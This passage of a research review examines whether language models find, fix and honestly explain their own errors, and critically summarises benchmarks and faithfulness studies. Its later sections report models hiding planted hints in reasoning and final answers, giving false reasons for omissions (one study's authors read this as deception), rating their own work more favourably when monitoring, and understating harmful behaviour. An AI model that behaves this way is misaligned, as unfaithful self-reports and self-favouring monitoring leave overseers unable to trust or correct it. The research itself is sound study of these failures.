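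That last result contrasts with SHREC, where o1, from the same family, did no better than giving the same answer every time. Whether a model can detect errors therefore depends on the task. It can check a step in algebra by redoing it, but it cannot work out the annotators' standards of rudeness by repeating its judgment.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* suggests that noticing errors is partly a skill that models learn from labelled examples. Its method estimates the probability, at each step of a solution, that everything so far is valid, and identifies the error as the first step where this probability falls below one half. The method improved on ordinary training with step labels by 9.2%. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on many more labelled steps, had the best overall result, and a model trained on automatically generated labels instead did very poorly.

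Knowing that a solution is flawed is also easier than finding where it first went wrong. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that a solution can contain an invalid step and still reach the right answer, so checking the answer is not enough. Many checkers go through a solution in order and check whether each step follows from the problem and the steps already accepted, but this method can stop at the wrong step. For example, a solution might use "three more" where the problem says "three times as many", calculate correctly from there, and end up with half a passenger on a bus. The half passenger is easy to spot, but the mistake that needs correcting is several steps earlier.

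ProcessBench scores whether a model detects and locates an error, but not whether it can give the reason for it. Its annotators did not have to say what type of error they had found.

### Definitions without application

When a person can explain a concept, that is usually decent evidence that they can also recognise examples of it. A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly does not normally check whether the student can pick one out. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inference may fail for models, and specifies the assumptions behind it.

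Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant example or statement as valid or invalid. One interpretation, *f\**, is correct. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a short test can rule out all of those misunderstandings. A *keystone set* is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f\** on all of them must be *f\**. If a model's possible misunderstandings differ from people's, it can pass the same test and still have the wrong interpretation. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the legend of Potemkin's fake villages.

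To measure it, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, in three ways:

| Task | Example | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | Say whether a pair of words is a slant rhyme | about 28% |
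| Generation | Write a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
| Editing | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 40% |

Classification is the task closest to detecting an error, because the model must say whether a given example fits a description. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models were wrong about 28% of the time on this task. They report this as a rate of 0.55 because they doubled the figure so that guessing between two options would score 1. The models did much better than guessing, and better than most models did on SHREC, but much worse than a 94% score on definitions would suggest.

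*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling exaggerates the problem, but it also halves the generation and editing rates, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled. A more serious objection is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. Students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and many people recognise concepts they could not define. The reply's author guesses that people would do better than the models but accepts that nobody measured this. Some of the answers counted as correct are also debatable. For the psychological biases, the models judged posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting", and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists.

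To address the objection that one definition is too small a test, Mancoridis and colleagues ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass. This improved the later results only modestly. However, they credited a model with understanding only if it then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

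In another test, models wrote an example of a concept and then judged it in a separate query. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted in 32% of cases and o3-mini's in under 2%. Several models that reason before answering were among the most consistent in this test, which suggests that some of the inconsistency comes from answering too quickly. But when models wrote new questions, answered them and graded their own answers, o3-mini contradicted itself more often than GPT-4o did.

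### How much the question format matters

A model might have the knowledge it needs but fail to use it because of how the question is asked. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tests this possibility with short stories about what people know. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of sour milk. A researcher can ask a model whether the shopper knows the milk is sour, what the shopper will do next, and whether that behaviour makes sense.

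Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about what characters knew, but only 28.9% of those about what they would do. Each question had two options, so guessing would have scored 50%. The model had just answered that the character did not know all the facts, but it apparently predicted what someone who knew them would do. When Saxena and colleagues reminded it of the character's state of mind, its score on behaviour rose to 63.2%. Also adding a small amount of training on related questions raised the score to 69.7%.

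So the model could do much better than its score on the plain question suggested. This supports the view that format explains part of the gap, but the recovery was incomplete and uneven. Showing Llama solved examples raised its score on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its score on judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. Judging behaviour is the closest task here to spotting a social error. GPT-oss-20B started at 3.1% on those judgements. The best result Saxena and colleagues mention for it was 42.2%, with solved examples from other kinds of story, which is still below chance. They also found much smaller gaps on another benchmark, and on a third, Qwen-2.5-7B was better at applying information about characters than at stating it. All three models are fairly small, and larger ones may behave differently.

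A reminder also requires someone to know in advance which fact matters, and a robot in use would have nobody to supply it.

Changing the format sometimes removes a gap entirely. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), twelve fine-tuned versions of a model all seemed worse than the original at commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again and accepted only a letter as the answer, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the original, and the researchers withdrew the claim that they were worse. But on logic questions, the letter-only format lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

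A fairer comparison on SHREC could show a model two segments, one with an error and one without, and ask which contains the error. The result would then not depend on how bad something has to be before the model labels it an error. A model that can tell the segments apart but rarely labels Jibo's behaviour as an error would do well, while a model that cannot tell them apart would score about 50%.

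### Noticing a fault while doing something else

In both ProcessBench and SHREC's detection task, the model is asked directly whether something is wrong. In practice, an assistant more often encounters a fault while doing another task. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) comes closer to this by giving models published grading schemes that contain defects. Some schemes have gaps, where no grade covers a case, and some have overlaps, where more than one grade applies. A model that notices a gap should report that no grade fits. Many models instead picked a grade as though the scheme were sound, which *One Scale, Four Texts* calls a repair.

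Models made fewer repairs when they could reason first. Under the "literal" instruction, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next repaired less with reasoning than without it on 23 of 40 items and more on only one. Under the "screener" instruction, it repaired less on 17 items and more on 3. Claude Haiku 4.5 also repaired fewer defects when it could reason, but it still repaired most of the gaps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 repaired far fewer and did report defects. Both always reasoned before answering, so something besides the chance to reason must explain their advantage over Haiku.

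## Can language models find the errors in their own answers?

Almost all the tests so far gave models someone else's work to judge, such as a robot's conversation or a published grading scheme. A model might find its own answer easier to check, because it can redo the work, or harder, because whatever produced a wrong answer may also make it look right. In early experiments, several teams reported gains from methods like Self-Refine, in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it.

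### Self-correction without outside help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced many of these gains to outside help. In some of the experiments, researchers had checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the process once they matched, so the model could revise only its wrong answers. On a multiple-choice test, a model could improve under this rule just by guessing again.

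Huang and colleagues then tested *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model tries to improve its answer without outside information. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its prompt. The table shows its accuracy on school mathematics problems and commonsense questions.

| | First answer | Reviewing, with right answers protected | One review, no help | Two reviews, no help |
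| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, commonsense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 also did worse on both tests after reviewing their answers. Some of the declines could be luck, since GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test and its final loss on commonsense amounts to four questions. GPT-3.5's drop on commonsense is far too large to be luck. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in the commonsense test often look relevant, and that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards a different option. Llama 2 still fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on mathematics with a neutral prompt, which said that its answer could be either correct or incorrect.

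Huang and colleagues found two other flaws in the earlier evidence. First, self-correction uses several responses per question, so a fair comparison should give the simpler method the same number. With nine responses per question, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers scored 83.0% on school mathematics, while a majority vote among separate answers scored 88.2%. Second, in one writing task, the request for a revision included instructions that were missing from the first prompt. When the researchers moved those instructions to the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1.

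*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) examined which part of self-correction fails. The researchers collected 2,186 reasoning traces from Google's PaLM 2 on simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first mistake or recognised that there was none only 52.9% of the time. PaLM 2 scored under 25% on its own traces. People with no special training agreed with one another almost perfectly on the four kinds of puzzle they annotated.

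Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was, had it replace that step, and let it continue from there. On puzzles about tracking swapped objects, this corrected 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% when they picked the step at random. It also turned 7% of right answers into wrong ones, because the model's reasoning can contain a mistake and still end correctly. The benefit therefore depends on how often the model is right to begin with. They calculated that an accuracy of 50% on these puzzles would rise to 68.6%, but one of 99% would fall to 92.8%.

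The claim in Tyen and colleagues' title that models "can correct" errors is fair but modest. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) points out that continuing from a correct beginning takes only the abilities needed to write the first answer. The procedure also gave PaLM 2 up to eight tries to produce a step that differed from the wrong one. Still, knowing the error's location helped much more than a random guess at it. In simulations, Tyen and colleagues found that for most puzzles the gains outweighed the losses once the locations were right about 60–70% of the time. GPT-4's overall score for locating errors was lower than that.

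Newer ones have replaced all the models tested in these two studies, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The warning about protected answers still applies to any new report of self-correction.

### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error in its answer because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025, since revised) separates these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter writes the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply for the model to continue. A model that corrects the user's 3 but leaves the 3 in its own reply evidently has the knowledge to correct the error.

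Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here means the share of items on which the model ends with the right answer. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% when the errors are in users' messages but 30% when the same errors are in its own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.30/0.80 = 0.625, or 62.5%. A blind spot of zero means the model is equally accurate in both cases. Because the blind spot is based on a ratio, accuracies of 8% and 3% would also give 62.5%, so it doesn't measure how many errors a model corrects overall.

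Tsui tested 14 open models that either had no reasoning mode or had it switched off, and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The errors came from 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems in which GPT-4.1 had planted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with real mistakes made by a language model. The table shows the models' average accuracy on each set.

| | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
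| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the model's own turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Error in the model's own turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

The models varied widely. Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the trivial errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from 0.4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had an average blind spot of 41.4%. It corrected 99.7% of trivial errors in a user's message, but only 42.7% of the same errors in its own turn.

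The two versions differ in more than who appears to have made the error. When a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, the model has something to respond to, but when the model's own reply already contains an answer, the task is finished and the model may stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these influences, and makes claims only about conversational role, not about whether a model recognises its own writing.

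When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average, with no training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. This is good evidence that the models had the knowledge to correct their errors, but it doesn't show that "Wait" should be added to every answer. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the hint is always appropriate there. In ordinary use, most answers may be right, and GPT-3.5's results on commonsense questions show that asking a model to reconsider can make its answers much worse.

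Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to train models after the initial training on large amounts of text. In five common datasets of this kind, at least half of the examples contained no correction markers, such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm". In a dataset written by reasoning models, the median example contained 170. The usual examples show polished answers, so a model gets little practice continuing after a mistake.

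An experiment supports this explanation. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 traces that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On school mathematics, the model recovered from 36.3% of the errors in its own turn, up from 1.9%. Its accuracy with errors in users' messages fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also makes the measured blind spot smaller, but most of the improvement was real. Over 98% of the training traces were not mathematical, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics.

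In two small models, Tsui also measured how internal activity differed between the two versions, and used the difference to shift each model towards its state when the error was in the user's message. At one shift strength, Llama-3.1-8B's recovery rate on school mathematics rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the models' internal states in this direction, so it probably works in some other way.

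### Errors the models made themselves

The 64.5% figure is for errors that the tested models had not made. Tsui therefore also tested Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on their own naturally occurring errors, showing each model its wrong solutions as though a user had written them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the problem set.

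Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2% of the planted errors in school mathematics when they appeared in users' messages, but only 9.9% of its own errors on ProcessBench, the collection of mathematical solutions. The difficulty of the problems explains some of the difference, though excluding the two hardest sources raised the second figure only to 12.4%. The model often would not have made the planted mistakes itself, whereas a natural mistake may come from a gap in its knowledge, which hiding who made the mistake does not fill.

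Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the errors that the models could have caught in their own answers but didn't. The remaining errors are ambiguous because the score requires a right final answer, so a model that noticed the flaw but could not solve the problem counts as having failed. The samples are also small, with 76 to 274 errors each, and larger models may do better. But the results give little reason to expect a small model to find most of its mistakes if a developer pastes its answer into a new conversation.

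Hiding the source of an answer might still make a model judge it more strictly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that when ten frontier models judged outputs such as code and actions on a computer, they often rated the same output more favourably if it appeared to be their own. The effect was strongest for work a model had just produced, and much weaker or absent for work by people or other models. Developers who test how well a model monitors other models' work may therefore overestimate how well it will monitor its own.

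### Do weaker models correct more of their errors?

Li, whose test of error detection used only wrong solutions, also measured whether models could correct them. The models tried 500 of the more complex problems from a standard set of school mathematics problems, and each then worked on its own wrong solutions. It had to say whether a solution was correct, try to correct it without help, try again with a hint taken from its own attempt to locate the error, and finally try over up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

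| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems solved at first | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Recognised as wrong | 17 (57%) | 137 (82%) | 15 (10%) |
| Corrected without a hint | 5 (17%) | 45 (27%) | 43 (29%) |
| Corrected with a hint | 8 (27%) | 26 (15%) | 19 (13%) |
| Corrected in up to three rounds | 6 (20%) | 114 (68%) | 90 (61%) |

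Li calls the fourth row an *accuracy-correction paradox* because the strongest model corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests this happens because stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. A model can fix an arithmetic slip by recalculating, but it is likely to repeat a misunderstanding of the problem.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the paradox in that row is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and three more corrections would have given it the same rate as GPT-3.5. The confidence intervals overlap widely. The difference is much clearer in the three-round results, although each model had several chances to reach the right answer. The evidence about the depth of errors is weaker still, because each model classified its own mistakes. By those labels, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's.

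A real difference could also have a simpler explanation. Each model had to correct only the problems it had failed, so the models faced different sets of problems. DeepSeek had already solved most of the problems that the others got wrong, so the ones it failed were probably harder for any model. To test whether strong models are worse at self-correction, researchers would have to compare the models on errors in the same problems.

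Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of its 148 wrong solutions but corrected 43, so at least 28 of the corrected solutions were ones it had judged to be right. It may simply have solved those problems again and reached a different answer. A model's ability to correct errors can therefore differ from its ability to detect them. Tyen and colleagues found that models could repair an error but not find it.

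The paper's abstract states that hints hurt all three models, but they hurt only two. DeepSeek corrected more errors with a hint (8) than without one (5). Li reports no localisation scores, so it is unclear whether the hints pointed to the wrong steps or whether even correct hints kept the models on a bad approach.

Whether or not the paradox holds, a stronger model has less to gain from revising every answer. If DeepSeek revised all 500 solutions at the rates in the table, it would fix 5, so it would end up with more right answers only if it spoiled fewer than 5 of the 470 it already had. GPT-3.5 could spoil up to 44 of its 332 and still improve its total. Li gave the models only wrong answers to revise, so the experiment cannot show whether either model would improve overall.

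### Locating an error in separate steps

Samanta and colleagues suspected that models struggle to locate their errors partly because ordinary reasoning has no clear boundaries between steps. In their method, the model writes one complete thought at a time, such as a single calculation or deduction. When an answer is wrong, the model reviews the numbered thoughts, identifies the first bad one, and starts again from the point just before it. For comparison, they had models reason in continuous text and quote the passage that contained the error.

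They tested eight open models, from 3 to 120 billion parameters, on about 540 problems in mathematics, science and commonsense. What matters most is whether the part the model keeps is free of errors. With separate thoughts, this was the case 60–80% of the time, compared with 30–45% for continuous text. A new attempt was two to four times as likely to succeed when the kept part was clean. (Easier problems may make both steps easier, so the clean start need not account for all of that.)

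Samanta and colleagues checked whether models were always marking their first thought as the error, which would guarantee that the part they kept was error-free. They found that the larger models' choices clustered around the right step, while the smaller models more often chose a step that was too late. The "right" step was itself an estimate from three other language models, which all chose the same step in only 51% of cases. Their agreement was also low for continuous text, even with a generous tolerance, so some of the measured advantage of separate thoughts may reflect a less reliable standard for comparison.

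With this method, accuracy rose by 20–40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but only because the system had access to the right answers and used them to show the models which solutions needed correcting. Without that help, the models changed 10.9% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.2% of their wrong answers. At those rates, a model that started with 60 right answers out of 100 would lose six or seven of them and gain two or three.

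Checking each answer nine times instead of once did not solve the problem. When the system revised an answer only if the model judged it wrong all nine times, the models spoiled fewer right answers (6.0%) but also fixed fewer wrong ones (3.5%). It helped to return to the first answer whenever the model called an answer wrong but then could not find an error in it, or ran out of attempts. With this rule, the models fixed more answers than they spoiled in nearly every round. The full method also beat two earlier ones on every model except the smallest. Samanta and colleagues devised the rule after seeing where the models lost right answers, so it needs to be tested on new problems.

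So models can locate their own errors better than the 2023 results suggested, at least when their reasoning is laid out in clear steps. Their main weakness is still in deciding whether an answer contains an error at all.

### Reasoning models

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and often revise their reasoning as they go. Tsui found that these models had little or no blind spot. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own turn with its reasoning mode off and 84.3% with it on. Adding "Wait" while the mode was off worked about as well, at 86.8%. One reasoning version of Llama even did slightly better on school mathematics when the error was in its own turn.

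These errors were also planted, so the results show that the models often recover from a mistake they know how to fix. A mistake in a reasoning model's final answer has already got past any checking in the trace, so it may well be harder to find than the average mistake. Tsui's check on natural errors did not include reasoning models. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it plants errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the trace and tests whether the model recovers before answering.

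A model normally gives the answer it scored highest, so checking the same scores again cannot reveal an error. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) presents evidence that a model could instead use a separate internal signal, which is related to its stated confidence. This signal predicted which errors the model could correct, while nothing in its outward behaviour did. The paper hypothesises that reasoning models have learned to use the signal to decide when to backtrack.

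It is hard to say how far these findings apply to the leading models of late 2026. The newest closed model in Tsui's results is Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. Experimenters cannot write the start of the reply for most closed models, so they cannot run the same test on them. The three models Li tested are older still, and Samanta and colleagues tested only open models well below the current frontier.

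### Which step made an agent fail?

Tests on *agents* include somewhat newer models. An agent is a system in which a language model takes a series of actions, such as visiting websites or running code, to reach a goal. Some systems combine several agents. Errors are hard to trace in agent systems because, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes, an agent can fail without any error message, and a bad early decision may have no visible effect until many steps later.

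*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, a model had to name the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Suppose one agent misreads a date on a website, another searches for events on that date, and a third reports the wrong event. The misreading is the decisive error if the right date would have led to the right event.

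The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs, but the best score for identifying the exact step was 14.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the agent is easier because one agent may act many times, and picking any of its steps identifies the right agent. The task is also difficult for people. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their own.

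These tests differ slightly from a model checking its own answer. GPT-4o ran the agents in all the automatically built systems, but a judge receives their work as a record to analyse, not as its own earlier turns. The judge is also told that the run failed, so it only has to locate the error. Samanta and colleagues' models had the most trouble with deciding whether there was an error at all.

Later results on the same runs are better but still low. *FALAT* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4, when simply asked, named the exact step in 38.8% of failures from the automatically built systems and 18.9% of those from a hand-designed system. With a guided search through the steps that depended on one another, the best configuration reached 46.0% and 29.1%. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods, including judges from nine families of language model, on 126 runs from the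 automatically built systems. The best method picked the right step in 45.2% of them, compared with 11.9% for picking a step at random.

Models often place an error close to the right step without identifying the step exactly. In *DeFA* (2026), models that went through all 184 runs step by step named the exact step where the error occurred in 22–27% of cases, but came within three steps of it in about 60%. A guess that close could help an engineer, but it wouldn't help a program that automatically restarts the run from the step before the supposed error if the real error came earlier.

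Newer models still struggle to locate errors without help. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 on another set of failures from long runs. When the models read a whole run at once, they named the right step only 2–4% of the time. The paper's own tool, which gives the analysis more structure, raised this to 28–31%. AgentRx, a system described in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, takes a similar approach. A model writes down conditions that a correct run should meet, the system checks each step against them, and a judge receives the list of violations instead of only the raw record. As with separate thoughts in mathematics, models seem to locate errors better when the search is divided into smaller questions.

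Low scores can also reflect disagreement about which step counts as the error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines runs in which agents often failed by leaving something undone. The labels for these omissions mark the point at which the agent gave up, usually late in the run. GPT-4o tended to pick an earlier root cause, which is arguably more useful and closer to Zhang and colleagues' definition, but it scored worse than a rule that always names the last step. When the researchers told it to look for the point of giving up, its accuracy rose to 85% on one set of runs and 31% on another, still below the rule's accuracy on both.

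## When a model explains its own mistake, does it report the real cause?

An engineer who has found the step where an agent went wrong still needs to know why the model took that step, and can ask it. The model answers by writing new text based on the conversation so far. That conversation includes the mistake but may contain no record of its cause, and researchers disagree about whether the model has any other access to the cause.

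People have a similar problem. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) recounts a 1977 study in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people why they preferred one item to another. Their reasons were plausible, but further investigation showed that the reasons were made up. This is called *confabulation*, which means giving a false explanation while believing it to be true.

To check a model's explanation, researchers therefore have to establish the cause in some other way.

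### Finding the cause by experiment

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) did this for mistakes that models make on ordinary requests. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing a function, randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. It actually returns numbers from 2 to 11, because the function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2.

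A model asked about this mistake could reasonably reply that it had slipped up in the arithmetic. The researchers tested the cause directly by renaming the inputs. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses to the original script, but in only 1 of 30 when the inputs were called "a" and "b", which leaves the arithmetic unchanged. The names "multiplier" and "offset" did not trigger the mistake either, but "upper" and "lower" did. Gemma was evidently relying on what the names suggested, and 2 to 9 is about what a function with those names would normally return.

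Karvonen and colleagues automated this procedure. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour recurs. An investigation costs one or two dollars. Repetition matters because models vary from one response to the next, and Herrewijnen and colleagues criticise tests of faithfulness that rely on a single response. The method identifies what in the prompt triggers a mistake, but not the computation inside the model or the training that made the model sensitive to the trigger.

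### Planting a hint

In most tests of faithfulness, researchers introduce the cause of a mistake themselves and check whether the model mentions it. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

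*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, used six kinds of hint. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces mentioned only 25% of the hints that influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned 39%. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, its traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning trace included an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model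 may have changed since the earlier study, and that the new test used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The scoring method can make a large difference. Young scored the same traces once by asking Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and once by searching for telltale words, such as "professor", and asking a panel of three language models about the remaining traces.

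| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

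Almost every trace influenced by the professor's opinion apparently mentioned the professor, but in nearly half of them Claude Sonnet 4 did not classify the reasoning as dependent on that opinion. A trace might mention the opinion and then give other reasons for the same answer. Whether that is faithful depends on whether those reasons had any effect on the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues the opposite, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might, for example, prompt a model to look for arguments in favour of B, and those arguments might then determine its answer. The trace would be incomplete, but the reasons in it would be true. In other cases, a model may be right not to mention the hint because the hint didn't affect its answer. Young ran each question once with each hint and once without, so a few of the switches to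 the hinted option were probably due to chance.

These tests concern the reasoning trace, which users may never read. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression. But the prompt asked the models to choose an option, not to say what had influenced them, so leaving out the hint was not necessarily concealment.

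### Asking the model why

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open reasoning models 50 questions, such as to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each question, there was one item the models almost always included, such as Einstein. The researchers then inserted into the model's reasoning trace a reason to leave that item out, worded as if the model had written it. Some reasons were mild, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

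| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists that kept the item, mild reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Lists that kept the item, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Replies that disclosed the mild reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Replies that disclosed the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

The inserted reasons clearly caused the omissions, since over 99% of lists included the item when those reasons were absent. The models usually gave a different reason for the omission, for example that Einstein overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention.

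The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues describe asking the question about all 30,000 lists, including those that still contained Einstein, where the model had no omission to explain. If they counted those lists, DeepSeek-R1's rate for mild reasons could be as high as 63% among the lists that left the item out, but its rate for extreme reasons would still be only about 7%.

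Qwen3-235B disclosed the mild reasons four times as often as the extreme ones. Both kinds were in the same place in the trace, so the model presumably had equal access to them, and lack of access can't explain the difference. The model may have avoided repeating something offensive, or it may not have treated such an odd passage as its own reasoning. Hao and colleagues favour deception as the explanation. They found that Qwen3-8B's internal activity during the false explanations resembled activity associated with flattery and dishonesty. But the correlations they report (0.56 and 0.41) are the highest across all the items, so they are weak evidence of an intention to deceive.

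Asking a model why an action was taken also invites it to justify the action. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes a small test in which three models explained 20 wrong actions by another agent. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of them, and Gemini justified 19, for example by describing a wrong action as caution about costs. The models were not defending their own actions, so at least some of the bad explanations must come from a general tendency to make sense of whatever happened.

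### Using an explanation to predict behaviour

A planted hint tests whether an explanation mentions one particular cause. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests more broadly whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the main reason. An observer who reads this should be better at guessing the model's answer for a similar but younger patient.

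The researchers had five language models act as observers. Each made a prediction without the explanation and another with it. The measure, *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the NSG is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. An explanation that lowers accuracy has a negative NSG.

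The test covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and used 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Each model's explanations helped on average, with an NSG of 11% to 37% and a gain in plain accuracy of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Some explanations misled all five observers, about 6–9% of those from the larger models and 13–15% of those from the two smallest. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car should do when going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It went straight, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Its stated principle would have given the same answer both times. (The models answered each question only once, so chance could have played a part, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.)

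These results are about ordinary judgements rather than known mistakes. An explanation can reveal which features of patients a model generally considers without showing why it misjudged a particular patient. Models are also much worse at describing their behaviour in general terms. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct reports of how they would act in a described situation correlated at only 0.04 with how they did act, and models understated their harmful behaviour.

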